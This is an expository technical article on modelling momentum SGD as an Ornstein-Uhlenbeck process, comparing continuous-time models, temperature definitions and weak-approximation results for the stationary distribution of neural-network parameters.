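# SGD with momentum as an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process: stationary distributions and implicit regularisation

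## Momentum, gradient noise and the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a standard method for fitting the parameters of machine-learning models, especially neural networks. At each step, it uses a small random sample of the training data to estimate the direction in which the model's error falls fastest, then moves the parameters slightly in that direction. Most practitioners add momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. If the step size stays constant, the parameters generally approach a minimum of the error and then keep jittering around it, because each random sample gives a slightly different direction.

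An Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process describes the motion of a point when a restoring force pulls it towards a centre and random kicks push it about. Its long-run distribution is a Gaussian with a known formula. Near a minimum, SGD behaves enough like this process that theorists use the formula to work out how far the parameters stray and in which directions. Much of the interest comes from the hope that the same distribution helps explain implicit regularisation, the tendency of a training algorithm to end at some solutions rather than others with the same training error.

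### The heavy-ball update

Take a model with parameter vector θ and N training examples, and let ℓₙ(θ) be the loss (the error) on example n. The training loss L(θ) is the average of the ℓₙ(θ). Its gradient g(θ) requires a pass through all the data, so SGD draws a batch of S examples at random and averages over those alone:

ĝ(θ) = (1/S) Σ ∇ℓₙ(θ), summed over the batch

Averaged over all possible draws, ĝ equals g. Plain SGD then makes the update θ ← θ − ηĝ, where the learning rate η sets the length of the step. SGD with heavy-ball momentum stores a velocity v alongside the parameters:

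v ← βv − ĝ(θ),  θ ← θ + ηv

The momentum β lies between 0 and 1, and 0.9 is a common choice. When β = 0, the velocity is the negative of the latest gradient, and the method reduces to plain SGD.

What momentum does becomes clear on unrolling the recursion, as Lin, Liu and Lin (2025), in *Different Momentum Update Rules*, do line by line. Start from v = 0. The first velocity is −ĝ₁, the second is −(ĝ₂ + βĝ₁), the third is −(ĝ₃ + βĝ₂ + β²ĝ₁), and so on. The velocity is therefore a weighted sum of all past gradients, in which a gradient that is j steps old has weight βʲ. After k steps the weights add up to (1 − βᵏ)/(1 − β), which tends to

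1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β).

For β = 0.9 the weights on past gradients sum to 10, and the ten most recent gradients account for about 65% of that. If the gradient hardly changes over those ten steps, each step is about η/(1 − β) times the gradient. The factor η/(1 − β) is called the effective learning rate, the step size at which plain SGD moves about as far. It is also the total effect of a single gradient, which moves the parameters by η times itself at once, by ηβ at the next step, by ηβ² at the one after, and so on.

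Momentum no longer acts as a plain rescaling of the learning rate in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the gradient there can reverse within a few steps.

### Two conventions in software

Libraries differ in where they put the learning rate η in the momentum update. The documentation of PyTorch's *SGD* gives the rule above with the sign of v reversed, so the new gradient enters the velocity at full weight and the learning rate multiplies the result. The JAX library Optax does the same in its standard SGD. Keras' *SGD* puts the learning rate inside the velocity, so that v ← βv − ηĝ and θ ← θ + v. With a constant learning rate, both forms give the same parameters, because the Keras velocity is η times the velocity in the rule above. They differ only when the learning rate changes during training. Lin and colleagues point out that a cut in η immediately shrinks the contribution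 of all past gradients in the PyTorch form, while in the Keras form past gradients stay scaled by the learning rate at which they were added. A stationary distribution presupposes constant settings, so the two forms are equivalent here.

The other convention multiplies the new gradient by 1 − β:

m ← βm + (1 − β)ĝ,  θ ← θ − ηm

Now the weights on past gradients add up to 1, m is a true average, and the effective learning rate is η itself. According to the Optax documentation, both kinds of accumulator are common in the literature, and the library offers them as "trace" and "ema" (exponential moving average). PyTorch's dampening option, off by default, multiplies every gradient after the first by one minus the chosen value, so setting it to β gives the averaging form, apart from a discrepancy that fades as the first gradient's weight decays. Copying η = 0.1 and β = 0.9 from one convention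 to the other changes the effective learning rate tenfold, from 1 to 0.1 or the reverse. Everything below uses the first convention, with the gradient at full weight.

*The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (Wang, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which momentum makes each step less noisy but barely changes the noise accumulated over many steps. It compares plain SGD with the averaging form of momentum at the same η, taking the gradients to be independent Gaussian draws with a fixed mean and variance σ². Momentum multiplies the variance of each single step by (1 − β)/(1 + β), which is 1/19 at β = 0.9. But consecutive steps now share most of their gradients, so their errors add up instead of cancelling. After k steps, the variance of the parameters is kη²σ² under plain SGD. Under momentum it is smaller by at most 2βη²σ²/(1 − β²), which at β = 0.9 is about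 the variance plain SGD accumulates in nine and a half steps. After a thousand steps, the path with momentum looks much smoother, but the variance of its end point is only about 1% smaller. So in this example the effective learning rate governs the accumulated noise as well as the average movement. The example has no minimum, however, so nothing pulls the parameters back.

### The loss near a minimum

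To add the pull, expand the loss around a minimum θ*. The first derivatives vanish there, which leaves, to second order,

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*).

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ*. Its eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue h is the curvature in its direction, which is large where the loss rises steeply from the minimum and near zero where it is almost flat. The gradient of the quadratic is H(θ − θ*), so the pull towards the minimum grows in proportion to the distance from it, as with a spring.

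Along one eigenvector, with θ* = 0 and no noise, plain gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − ηh at every step. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use this case to show the limits of a continuous-time description. If ηh = 0.01, the fraction of the starting distance left after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366, close to the 0.368 given by the smooth exponential decay e^(−ηht). If ηh = 1.5, θ crosses the minimum at every step and still converges, which no smooth exponential decay does. If ηh > 2, θ diverges.

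The quadratic loss is itself an assumption, and a strained one for neural networks. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), who did much to establish the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck picture of SGD in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, require every eigenvalue of H to be positive. They expect the approximation to hold once the parameters have settled around a deep minimum, and say little is known in general about the earlier search phase. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that the Hessian of a trained network usually has many eigenvalues near zero, and sometimes a few negative ones even at the end of training. They handle the zeros by considering only the curved directions, but leave the negative eigenvalues as an open inconsistency.

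### Gradient noise

C denotes the covariance matrix of the gradient of a single example, chosen at random. The average of S independent draws has covariance C/S, so a batch four times as large halves the typical error in the gradient estimate. At a minimum, the single-example gradients average to zero, but they need not each be zero.

The simplest example, which Mandt and colleagues also use, is to estimate the mean of some data by minimising the average of ½(xₙ − θ)². The curvature is 1 everywhere, the minimum is the mean of the data, and the gradient from example n is θ − xₙ. At the minimum these gradients average to zero, but their variance C equals the variance of the data. With a constant learning rate, SGD therefore keeps moving θ towards the mean of the current batch.

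The analysis usually makes two further assumptions, that the noise is Gaussian and that C is constant over the region in which the parameters move. The first is justified by the central limit theorem, since ĝ is an average over many examples, but how well it holds for real networks has to be measured. Kunin and colleagues discuss a case, due to Ali and colleagues, in which the second fails completely. The model y = xθ is fitted to data in which every y is zero. At θ = 0 every single-example gradient vanishes, so the noise dies out as the parameter approaches the minimum and SGD comes to rest there, whereas a model with constant C predicts permanent fluctuation. Kunin and colleagues regard this as a pathological edge case, because the data contain no noise. However, a network large enough to fit every training example exactly is in a rather similar position, so the assumption of constant C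 matters for such networks too.

### Brownian motion and the one-dimensional process

Brownian motion W(t), or the Wiener process, is the continuous-time version of a random walk. It starts at zero, its changes over non-overlapping time intervals are independent, and its change over an interval of length t is Gaussian with mean zero and variance t. Its typical distance from the start therefore grows like √t, without limit.

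The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process adds a pull back to the centre:

dx = −a x dt + b dW,  with a > 0

Over a short interval Δt, x changes by −a x Δt + b√Δt ξ, where ξ is a fresh standard Gaussian number. For Ornstein and Uhlenbeck, x was the velocity of a small particle in a fluid, with friction producing the −a x term and molecular collisions producing the noise (Godrèche and Luck, 2018, *Characterising the nonequilibrium stationary states of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes*).

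Two short calculations give everything that matters. For the mean, the kicks average to zero, so the mean shrinks at rate a and equals x(0)e^(−at). The time 1/a is the relaxation time, over which the process forgets most of its starting point. For the spread, let q be the average of x². After a short interval the new value is (1 − aΔt)x + b√Δt ξ. Square this and average. The cross term drops out because ξ is independent of x, and what remains is (1 − aΔt)²q + b²Δt. To first order in Δt this means

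dq/dt = −2a q + b².

The pull toward zero reduces the second moment q at a rate proportional to q, while the noise increases it at a constant rate. The two rates balance when q = b²/(2a). Since the mean decays to zero, this is also the stationary variance. The stationary distribution is Gaussian because x is a sum of Gaussian noise increments, each of which decays after it arrives.

When ηh is small, plain SGD on one parameter with curvature h and single-example gradient variance c can be modelled as an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. With one step as the unit of time, a = ηh and b = η√(c/S), where S is the batch size. The stationary variance is then ηc/(2hS) and the relaxation time is 1/(ηh) steps. A larger batch narrows the stationary distribution without changing the relaxation time, while a larger learning rate widens the distribution and shortens the relaxation time.

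### Many dimensions

With many parameters the numbers a and b become matrices:

dx = −A x dt + √(2D) dW

The drift matrix A describes the pull, and the diffusion matrix D, which is symmetric, describes the strength and direction of the noise. A stationary state exists if every eigenvalue of A has a positive real part. The argument for the one-dimensional variance carries over term by term, and the covariance matrix Σ of the stationary state solves the Lyapunov equation

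AΣ + ΣAᵀ = 2D.

In one dimension D = b²/2 and the equation reduces to 2aΣ = b², as before. In general it is a linear system for the entries of Σ, which a computer can solve directly when the matrices are not too large. If A is symmetric, the solution in the basis of its eigenvectors is Σᵢⱼ = 2Dᵢⱼ/(aᵢ + aⱼ), where the aᵢ are the eigenvalues of A. For SGD with momentum, the state x must contain both the parameters and the velocity, which doubles the size of the matrices and makes A asymmetric.

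Godrèche and Luck show that when the product AD is symmetric, Σ = A⁻¹D and the stationary state is an equilibrium, in which the process is statistically the same forwards and backwards in time. When AD is not symmetric, the stationary distribution still does not change, but a probability current keeps circulating within it. For plain SGD, where A = ηH and D = η²C/(2S), AD is symmetric exactly when HC = CH, meaning that the noise and the curvature share the same principal directions, which is not guaranteed.

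### Gibbs distributions and temperature

In statistical physics, a system at temperature T has a Gibbs distribution, in which the probability density of a state x with energy U(x) is proportional to exp(−U(x)/T), in units that absorb Boltzmann's constant. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability near the lowest energy. Motion down the energy gradient with equal noise in all directions, dx = −∇U dt + √(2T) dW, has this stationary distribution. The one-dimensional Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process is the case U = ½ax² and T = b²/2, so its stationary distribution is a Gaussian with variance T/a = b²/(2a).

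In the analogy with training, the loss corresponds to the energy. If the gradient noise of plain SGD were equally strong in every direction, so that C = cI, the stationary distribution would be proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T) with T = ηc/(2S). Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size would then leave the distribution unchanged. With momentum, the effective learning rate η/(1 − β) replaces η, and τ = η/(2(1 − β)S) serves as the temperature.

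In a fluid, the same collisions cause both the friction and the kicks, so the two are linked through the temperature by the Einstein relation. The analogy breaks down in SGD, where the pull comes from H and the kicks from C, and no such law connects them. When the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, the stationary distribution is generally the Gibbs distribution of what Kunin and colleagues call the modified loss, rather than of the training loss.

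### Symbols in the main papers

The three papers on which most of the theory rests use clashing notation. The table translates it.

| Quantity | Symbol used here | Mandt and colleagues | Kunin and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | η | ε, inside the velocity | η | λ |
| Momentum | β | 1 − μ, where μ is the damping | β | μ |
| Hessian | H | A | H | K |
| Covariance of single-example gradients | C | C, also written BBᵀ | Σ | S times their C |
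| Covariance of batch gradient noise | C/S | C/S | Σ/S | C |
| Stationary covariance | Σ | Σ | κ⁻¹B, for parameters and velocities together | Σ |
| Drift matrix | A | no separate symbol | A | not used |
| Position of the minimum | θ* | 0 | μ | w*, then shifted to 0 |
| Time per step | 1 | 1 | η | 1, in discrete steps |

Some notation still differs between papers. In Liu and colleagues, η is the noise itself, and in Kunin and colleagues, λ is weight decay. Kunin and colleagues also define an inverse temperature κ = S(1 − β²), which is not the reciprocal of τ because their diffusion matrix includes the learning rate. Mandt and colleagues at one point use "effective learning rate" for ε/(μS), which includes the batch size. Here the term always means η/(1 − β).

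### Why a stationary distribution might bear on implicit regularisation

Ordinary, or explicit, regularisation adds a term to the loss, such as a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, to favour one kind of solution. Implicit regularisation has the same kind of effect without an added term. It matters most for models with more parameters than training examples, which can often reach the same lowest training loss at many parameter settings, some of which perform far better than others on new data. Since these settings have the same training loss, the starting point and the algorithm must determine which one training reaches.

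The stationary distribution is a natural place to look for the algorithm's contribution because it depends on η, β, S and C, none of which appears in L. Around a quadratic minimum, fluctuations with stationary covariance Σ raise the average loss above the minimum by ½ tr(HΣ), so SGD can have different average losses at two equally deep minima.

The Gaussian around a single minimum is centred on that minimum, so whatever its width, it does not shift the average parameters or imply that SGD favours this minimum over another. Showing that it does takes a further argument. One candidate is that SGD moves between minima often enough for their relative weights to be meaningful, but Mandt and colleagues note that the time to leave a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier.

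Another candidate is movement along a valley of minima, a connected set of parameter settings with the same lowest loss. The curvature along the valley floor is zero, so a = 0 in the stationary variance b²/(2a), and any noise in that direction would make the variance grow without limit, as in Brownian motion. Kunin and colleagues, however, take the noise covariance to vanish in the same directions as the Hessian. The linear model then has neither a restoring force nor noise along the valley, so any movement there must come from terms that the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck approximation leaves out.

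## From the update rule to drift, diffusion and temperature

Two derivations of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model for momentum SGD are in common use. They give the same spread of the parameters around the minimum, but their velocity variances differ by a factor of two at β = 0 and by about 5% at β = 0.9.

### Earlier versions of the model

The idea predates deep learning, and Mandt and colleagues place it in the literature on stochastic approximation, the study of algorithms that work from noisy measurements. They also note that Widrow and Stearns derived one of the same learning-rate formulas in 1985 from a stability argument about adaptive filters, signal-processing devices that tune themselves with a rule much like SGD. Other early work kept the steps discrete. Radons and colleagues (1990) and Leen and Moody (1993) tracked how the probability distribution of the parameters changes from one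 update to the next, and Yaida (2018) follows them in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent*.

In 2015, Li and co-workers derived a continuous-time equation for momentum SGD but did not prove that it approximates the algorithm. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei treated plain SGD as an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process in *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016) and extended the treatment to momentum in 2017.

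### One step as the unit of time

Mandt and colleagues work with the displacement per step, u = ηv. In terms of u, the heavy-ball update becomes

u ← βu − ηĝ(θ),  θ ← θ + u.

Over one step, u therefore changes by −(1 − β)u − ηĝ(θ). The term −(1 − β)u acts like friction (at β = 0.9, a tenth of the displacement disappears at every step), and −ηĝ(θ) is the push from the gradient. Four assumptions turn this into an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process:

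1. The gradient noise is Gaussian, so that ĝ(θ) = g(θ) + (1/√S)Bξ, where ξ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers and B is a matrix with BBᵀ = C.
2. The covariance C stays constant over the region in which the parameters move. A small learning rate helps, because it keeps that region small.
3. The steps are small enough for a differential equation to stand in for the step-by-step update.
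4. The loss is quadratic in that region with every eigenvalue of H positive, so the gradient is Hθ if the minimum is at θ = 0.

Under assumptions 1, 2 and 4, the change in u over one step is −(1 − β)u − ηHθ plus Gaussian noise with covariance η²C/S. Assumption 3 replaces the step by an interval dt and the noise by an increment of Brownian motion:

du = −(1 − β)u dt − ηHθ dt + (η/√S)B dW,  dθ = u dt.

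This is the direct model. Stack the parameters and the displacement into one state x = (θ, u), and it takes the standard form dx = −Ax dt + √(2D) dW. With a semicolon marking a new row of blocks, the drift and diffusion matrices are

A = [0, −I; ηH, (1 − β)I],  D = [0, 0; 0, η²C/(2S)].

In this model, noise enters only through u, so the parameters follow a smooth path, unlike the jagged path in the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model of plain SGD.

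Mandt and colleagues assume that C has full rank, because otherwise the stationary covariance would not have full rank either. They suggest adding a little artificial noise when this assumption fails. It fails whenever a network has at least as many parameters as training examples, as large networks can, because the gradients of N examples vary in at most N − 1 directions.

### Forward and backward differences

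Kunin and colleagues keep the velocity v and let each step last a time η, so that v is the rate of change of θ. They also include weight decay, which adds λθ to every gradient and so pulls the parameters towards zero. Since the new velocity is (θₖ₊₁ − θₖ)/η and the old one is (θₖ − θₖ₋₁)/η, the noiseless update is

(θₖ₊₁ − θₖ)/η − β(θₖ − θₖ₋₁)/η = −g(θₖ) − λθₖ.

The left side contains a forward difference and a backward difference. Each approximates the derivative dθ/dt, and replacing both by it would give (1 − β) dθ/dt = −g(θ) − λθ. That equation has no inertia, so it cannot overshoot the minimum as momentum does. Taylor expansion shows what it leaves out:

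(θₖ₊₁ − θₖ)/η ≈ θ′ + (η/2)θ″,  (θₖ − θₖ₋₁)/η ≈ θ′ − (η/2)θ″.

The two errors have opposite signs. Subtracting β times the backward difference from the forward difference therefore makes them add up, to (η/2)(1 + β)θ″. With this term kept and the gradient noise restored, the equation is

(η(1 + β)/2) θ″ + (1 − β) θ′ = −g(θ) − λθ + √(η/S) Bξ(t),

where ξ(t) is white noise, the formal derivative of Brownian motion. This is the difference model. It describes a particle of mass η(1 + β)/2 with friction 1 − β, moving in the potential L(θ) + (λ/2)|θ|² under a random force. Physicists call it an underdamped Langevin equation. The mass does not vanish at β = 0. Even plain SGD has a little inertia in this model, which accounts for the finite length of its steps.

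For a quadratic loss, dividing by the mass gives an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process in θ and v, which Kunin and colleagues write as dx = −Ax dt + √(2κ⁻¹D) dW with

A = [0, −I; 2(H + λI)/(η(1 + β)), 2(1 − β)I/(η(1 + β))],

D = [0, 0; 0, 2(1 − β)C/(η(1 + β))],

κ = S(1 − β²).

Here x is measured from the centre, which weight decay has moved. Along a direction of curvature h, the centre lies a fraction h/(h + λ) of the way from zero to the original minimum. Weight decay also raises every curvature from h to h + λ, but it leaves C unchanged because the added term is the same for every example. When these matrices go into the Lyapunov equation of the first section, the diffusion matrix is κ⁻¹D, not D.

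### Same spread, different speeds

The two models look less alike than they are, because they measure time differently. If a step lasts η in the direct model too, its equation becomes

ηθ″ + (1 − β)θ′ + Hθ = √(η/S) Bξ(t).

The friction, restoring force and noise match those of the difference model without weight decay. Only the mass differs, with η here and η(1 + β)/2 there.

To see what the mass affects, take one direction with curvature h and noise variance c, assume that H and C share their principal directions, and write m for the mass. In the stationary state no average changes, which gives three conditions:

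- The average of θ² is constant, so the average of θv is zero.
- The average of θv is constant, so the spring and the motion balance: h⟨θ²⟩ = m⟨v²⟩, where the angle brackets denote stationary averages.
- The average of v² is constant, so friction removes as much energy as the noise supplies: 2(1 − β)m⟨v²⟩ = ηc/S.

Together they give h⟨θ²⟩ = m⟨v²⟩ = ηc/(2(1 − β)S), which is τc. The variance of the parameters is τc/h whatever the mass, so the two models must agree on it. The variance of the velocity is τc/m, so there they must differ. (If H and C do not share principal directions, the position in one direction becomes correlated with the velocity in another, and the balance is more complicated.)

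| Quantity, for one direction and λ = 0 | Direct model | Difference model |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, when a step lasts η | η | η(1 + β)/2 |
| Friction | 1 − β | 1 − β |
| Variance of the parameter | τc/h | τc/h |
| Variance of the displacement per step | η²c/(2(1 − β)S) | η²c/((1 − β²)S) |
| The same at β = 0 | 0.5 η²c/S | η²c/S |
| The same at β = 0.9 | 5 η²c/S | 5.26 η²c/S |

At β = 0, both models can be checked against plain SGD, whose displacement −ηĝ has variance η²(c/S + h²⟨θ²⟩). The term h²⟨θ²⟩ comes from the gradient itself and is only about ηh/2 times c/S, so to leading order the variance is η²c/S. The difference model gives this value, and the direct model gives half of it. The same comparison works at any β if the curvature is small. The velocity is a sum of past gradients with weights 1, β, β² and so on. The variances of independent noises add with the squares of these weights, which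 sum to 1/(1 − β²). The direct model replaces the weights with a smooth exponential decay and the sum with an integral, which equals 1/(2(1 − β)).

Yaida derived a relation that tests the mass without any continuous-time approximation. The only assumption is that the distribution of parameters and velocities has stopped changing. The averages of θ², θv and v² must then be the same before and after an update, and for heavy-ball momentum this implies

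⟨θ · ∇L⟩ = ½(1 + β)η⟨v²⟩.

The relation holds for non-Gaussian noise, non-quadratic losses and large steps. For a quadratic loss in one direction, the left side is h⟨θ²⟩, so the relation becomes h⟨θ²⟩ = m⟨v²⟩, where m = η(1 + β)/2 is the mass in the difference model.

Another check involves no noise. *Heavy-Ball Momentum Method in Continuous Time and Discretization Error Analysis* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) constructs a differential equation that follows noiseless heavy-ball momentum to any chosen order in η. Its leading term is −∇L/(1 − β), and the next is −η(1 + β)∇²L∇L/(2(1 − β)³), where ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives. The velocity of a particle of mass η(1 + β)/2 under strong friction has exactly this correction, while a mass of η would make the correction 2/(1 + β) times too large. For a quadratic loss with curvature h, the correction is a fraction ηh(1 + β)/(2(1 − β)²)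 of the leading term. At β = 0.9 that is 95ηh, compared with ηh/2 for plain gradient descent. How small the learning rate must be therefore depends on (1 − β)² as well as on the curvature. With ηh = 0.001, the correction is 9.5% with momentum and 0.05% without.

Either model is adequate for describing the spread of the parameters. The difference model is better for quantities that depend on speed, such as the distance covered per step, although the improvement is small at the usual β = 0.9.

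### Two numbers that both look like a temperature

Although Kunin and colleagues call κ an inverse temperature, κ⁻¹ = 1/(S(1 − β²)) is not τ = η/(2(1 − β)S). The mass connects the two:

κ⁻¹ = τ/m,  with m = η(1 + β)/2.

A particle on a spring at temperature T has position variance T/h and velocity variance T/m. For momentum SGD, T = τc, so the velocity variance is τc/m = κ⁻¹c and the variance of the parameters, which correspond to position, is τc/h. Kunin and colleagues factor κ⁻¹ out of the whole covariance matrix, which leaves a factor of m in the parameter block. The parameter variance is still proportional to τ because κ⁻¹m = τ.

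For η = 0.1, β = 0.9 and S = 128, τ is about 0.0039, κ⁻¹ is about 0.041 and the mass is 0.095. Halving the learning rate halves τ, the mass and the variance of the parameters, but leaves κ⁻¹ unchanged. Reading κ⁻¹ as the temperature of the parameters would therefore wrongly imply that the learning rate has no effect on their spread. Doubling the batch size halves both τ and κ⁻¹.

Each number must be multiplied by the gradient noise to give a temperature. When the gradient noise differs between directions, Mandt and colleagues describe its covariance as a matrix-valued temperature.

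### The objection that no such limit exists

Yaida gives the main objection to treating SGD as a stochastic differential equation (SDE) under the heading "SGD≠SDE". If each step lasts a time η, SGD makes 1/η steps per unit of time, and each adds noise of covariance η²C/S. The total covariance is ηC/S, which goes to zero as η goes to zero and time becomes continuous. This leaves gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L, with no noise. For noise to remain in the limit, the covariance added per step would have to shrink like η, as it does for Brownian motion, but it shrinks like η².

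According to Yaida, derivations of a stochastic differential equation for SGD send η to zero in one place and hold it fixed in another. The 2016 paper by Mandt and colleagues does this explicitly in the noise term, where one factor of the learning rate becomes dt and another stays in the coefficient √(η/S).

Shrinking the batch in proportion to η would preserve the noise in the limit as η → 0, but Yaida dismisses this as unphysical because a batch cannot hold less than one example. Wang and colleagues express the same condition in terms of the gradient noise, whose standard deviation must grow like 1/√η as η falls for the limit to be noisy. If it grows more slowly, the limit is in general gradient flow. One can still treat a real training run as one member of a family of problems whose noise grows at the required rate. The limit then describes the family, but this does not establish how well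 it describes the run.

Because of this inconsistency, the continuous-time equation also differs numerically from the exact stationary relations. It uses the covariance of the batch gradient, C/S, while they use the full second moment, C/S + ggᵀ, because the average gradient also contributes to the size of a step. Near a quadratic minimum, the extra term is ηh/(2 − ηh) times C/S, which is about 5% at ηh = 0.1 and 100% at ηh = 1. Yaida accepts that the difference is negligible when ηh is much smaller than 1 and the noise is Gaussian.

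Yaida is right about the limit, but what matters for training is how well an equation with a finite η describes SGD at that same η. Kunin and colleagues answer the objection without taking a limit. They keep the discretisation error and the noise in the same equation and evaluate its solution at the times η, 2η, 3η and so on.

### Modified equations and weak approximation

The approach comes from numerical analysis. *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms* (Li, Tai and E, 2017) illustrates it with a wave that travels at constant speed, computed on a grid by a standard scheme. The computed wave also smears out, as if by diffusion, at a rate proportional to the grid spacing. The smearing disappears as the spacing goes to zero, but at the finite spacing a computer must use, the scheme follows a modified equation with a diffusion term more closely than it follows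 the original. Li and colleagues treat SGD as the scheme and the learning rate as the spacing.

They then need to define closeness. SGD draws its randomness from batches and the differential equation draws its own from Brownian motion, so there is no reason for a path of one to stay near a path of the other. What can be close is the distribution. An equation with solution X(t) is a weak approximation of order α if, for every function f that grows no faster than a polynomial,

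|E f(X(kη)) − E f(θₖ)| ≤ Kη^α  for every step k up to T/η,

where E denotes the average over the randomness and K does not depend on η. The function f could be the loss, say, or the squared distance from the minimum.

The proof works one step at a time. Over one step of plain SGD, the average change in the parameters is −η∇L, and the average product of two changes is given by η²(∇L∇Lᵀ + C/S). Li and colleagues choose the drift and the noise so that the differential equation reproduces these averages over a time η, with an error of order η^(α+1). A run of T/η steps accumulates that many errors, which leaves a total of order η^α. Two equations come out of this:

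- order 1: dθ = −∇L dt + √(ηC/S) dW
- order 2: dθ = −∇(L + (η/4)|∇L|²) dt + √(ηC/S) dW

The extra term at order 2 corrects for the finite step size. Along a direction of curvature h, each SGD step multiplies the average displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηh. The logarithm of this factor is −ηh − (ηh)²/2 − …, and the extra term supplies the −(ηh)²/2.

Li and colleagues point out that gradient flow with no noise is also an order-1 approximation, because the noise changes averages by amounts of order η, the same order as the permitted error. The variance of the parameters around a minimum is also proportional to η, so an order-1 bound cannot confirm the stationary variance. At order 2, the permitted error is of order η², which is small next to the variance, so the noise covariance must be correct.

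In their simplest example, the loss is θ² up to a constant, the average of (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)². SGD picks one of the two at random at each step, so θ ← (1 − 2η)θ ± 2η. The long-run variance is η/(1 − η), while the order-1 equation gives η and the order-2 equation gives η/(1 + η). At η = 0.1 these are 0.111, 0.100 and 0.091, so the order-2 equation is less accurate here. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns how fast the error shrinks with η, not its size at a given η. Li and colleagues ran their simulations at η = 0.005, where all three values lie within 1% of each other, and the averages over 5,000 runs agreed with the prediction.

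### Momentum and long runs

For momentum, Li and colleagues gave only a heuristic derivation in 2017, which leads to the direct model. They tested it on the same quadratic loss with η = 0.005 and β set to 0.65, 0.8 and 0.95. The average loss over 100,000 runs followed the prediction closely, including the oscillations at the highest β. But the loss depends only on the position, so its long-run level cannot distinguish the direct model from the difference model.

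The proof appeared in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018). It lets β approach 1 as the learning rate η falls, with (1 − β)/√η held fixed, and treats each step as lasting a time √η. If training starts from η = 0.1 and β = 0.9, for example, a learning rate of 0.001 goes with β = 0.99. Under this scaling the inertia remains in the limit, and the order-1 equation is the direct model in rescaled units. The orders now count powers of √η, so the error is proportional to √η at order 1 and to η at order 2. The theorem does not determine which mass is right, because the two masses converge as β approaches 1 and the remaining gap in the velocity variance is proportional to η, as is the error allowed at order 2. If β is held fixed instead, the theorem of Wang and colleagues implies that momentum acts only through the effective learning rate as η falls.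 *First and Second Order Approximations to Stochastic Gradient Descent Methods with Momentum* (2025) extends the order-1 and order-2 results to learning rates that vary during training.

All these bounds hold up to a fixed time T, and the constant K generally depends on T, whereas a stationary distribution describes the limit as T grows without bound. Li and colleagues say that they did not prove their approximation for a fixed η and arbitrarily long runs, and that it is not hard to construct cases where it fails. The two-function example suggests how this can happen. For η below ½, once θ lies between −1 and 1, no sequence of draws can move it out, but the Gaussian of the differential equation gives every region positive probability. If the loss had a second minimum beyond a barrier further out, the solution of the differential equation would eventually cross to it, but SGD never would.

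*Uniform-in-Time Weak Error Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms via Diffusion Approximation* (2019) removes the time limit for plain SGD, assuming that the loss is locally strongly convex, which roughly means that it curves upwards in every direction around the minimum. The paper suggests that its method might extend to momentum. *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent* (2017) notes that the error constant may grow with the number of parameters, a serious concern for a network with millions of them.

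Cui, Jiang and Sontag (2025), in *Small-Covariance Noise-to-State Stability of Stochastic Systems*, show that the state of the underdamped Langevin equation stays near the optimum with high probability if the noise is weak enough and the gradient grows suitably with the excess loss. Logistic regression satisfies only the weaker form of their condition, which guarantees stability for small noise but not for large noise. The result does not establish that momentum SGD follows the equation over long times. For a quadratic loss with constant noise, no such theorem is needed, because the update is linear and its long-run covariance has an exact formula at any stable learning rate.

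## The stationary distribution in continuous time

The Lyapunov equation determines the joint covariance of the parameters and the displacement per step. Mandt and colleagues solved it block by block and published a short formula for Σ, in which momentum SGD behaves like plain SGD at a higher learning rate. The formula is exact within the model when the gradient noise and the curvature share principal directions. Otherwise, a sign error in the derivation leaves out a term that grows quickly as β approaches 1.

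### Averages that stop changing

Take the direct model, with one step as the unit of time and the minimum at zero:

du = −(1 − β)u dt − ηHθ dt + (η/√S)B dW,  dθ = u dt.

Its stationary state is Gaussian, so the averages of products determine its shape. Three matrices hold them: Σ = ⟨θθᵀ⟩ for the parameters, V = ⟨uuᵀ⟩ for the displacements, and P = ⟨θuᵀ⟩ for the correlation between the two. Differentiating each product and averaging gives

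- dΣ/dt = P + Pᵀ
- dP/dt = V − (1 − β)P − ηΣH
- dV/dt = −2(1 − β)V − η(HP + PᵀH) + (η²/S)C

The term (η²/S)C comes from the noise alone. Over a short time dt, the random part of du has covariance (η²/S)C dt, which is of the same order as the other changes, so it cannot be dropped.

In the stationary state all three left-hand sides are zero. The equation for Σ then says that Pᵀ = −P, so P is antisymmetric. Its diagonal is zero, which means that a parameter has no correlation with its own displacement, though it may have one with the displacement of another parameter. The equation for P mixes symmetric and antisymmetric matrices, and each kind must balance separately:

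V = (η/2)(HΣ + ΣH),  (1 − β)P = (η/2)(HΣ − ΣH).

What remains is the equation for V:

2(1 − β)V = (η²/S)C − η(HP + PᵀH).

Mandt and colleagues argue that the bracket HP + PᵀH is zero. If it is, then (1 − β)V = η²C/(2S), and substituting the expression for V gives their result:

HΣ + ΣH = (η/((1 − β)S)) C = 2τC.

Plain SGD follows the same equation with η in place of η/(1 − β). In this model, η, β and S affect the spread of the parameters only through τ, so combinations with the same τ produce the same stationary distribution.

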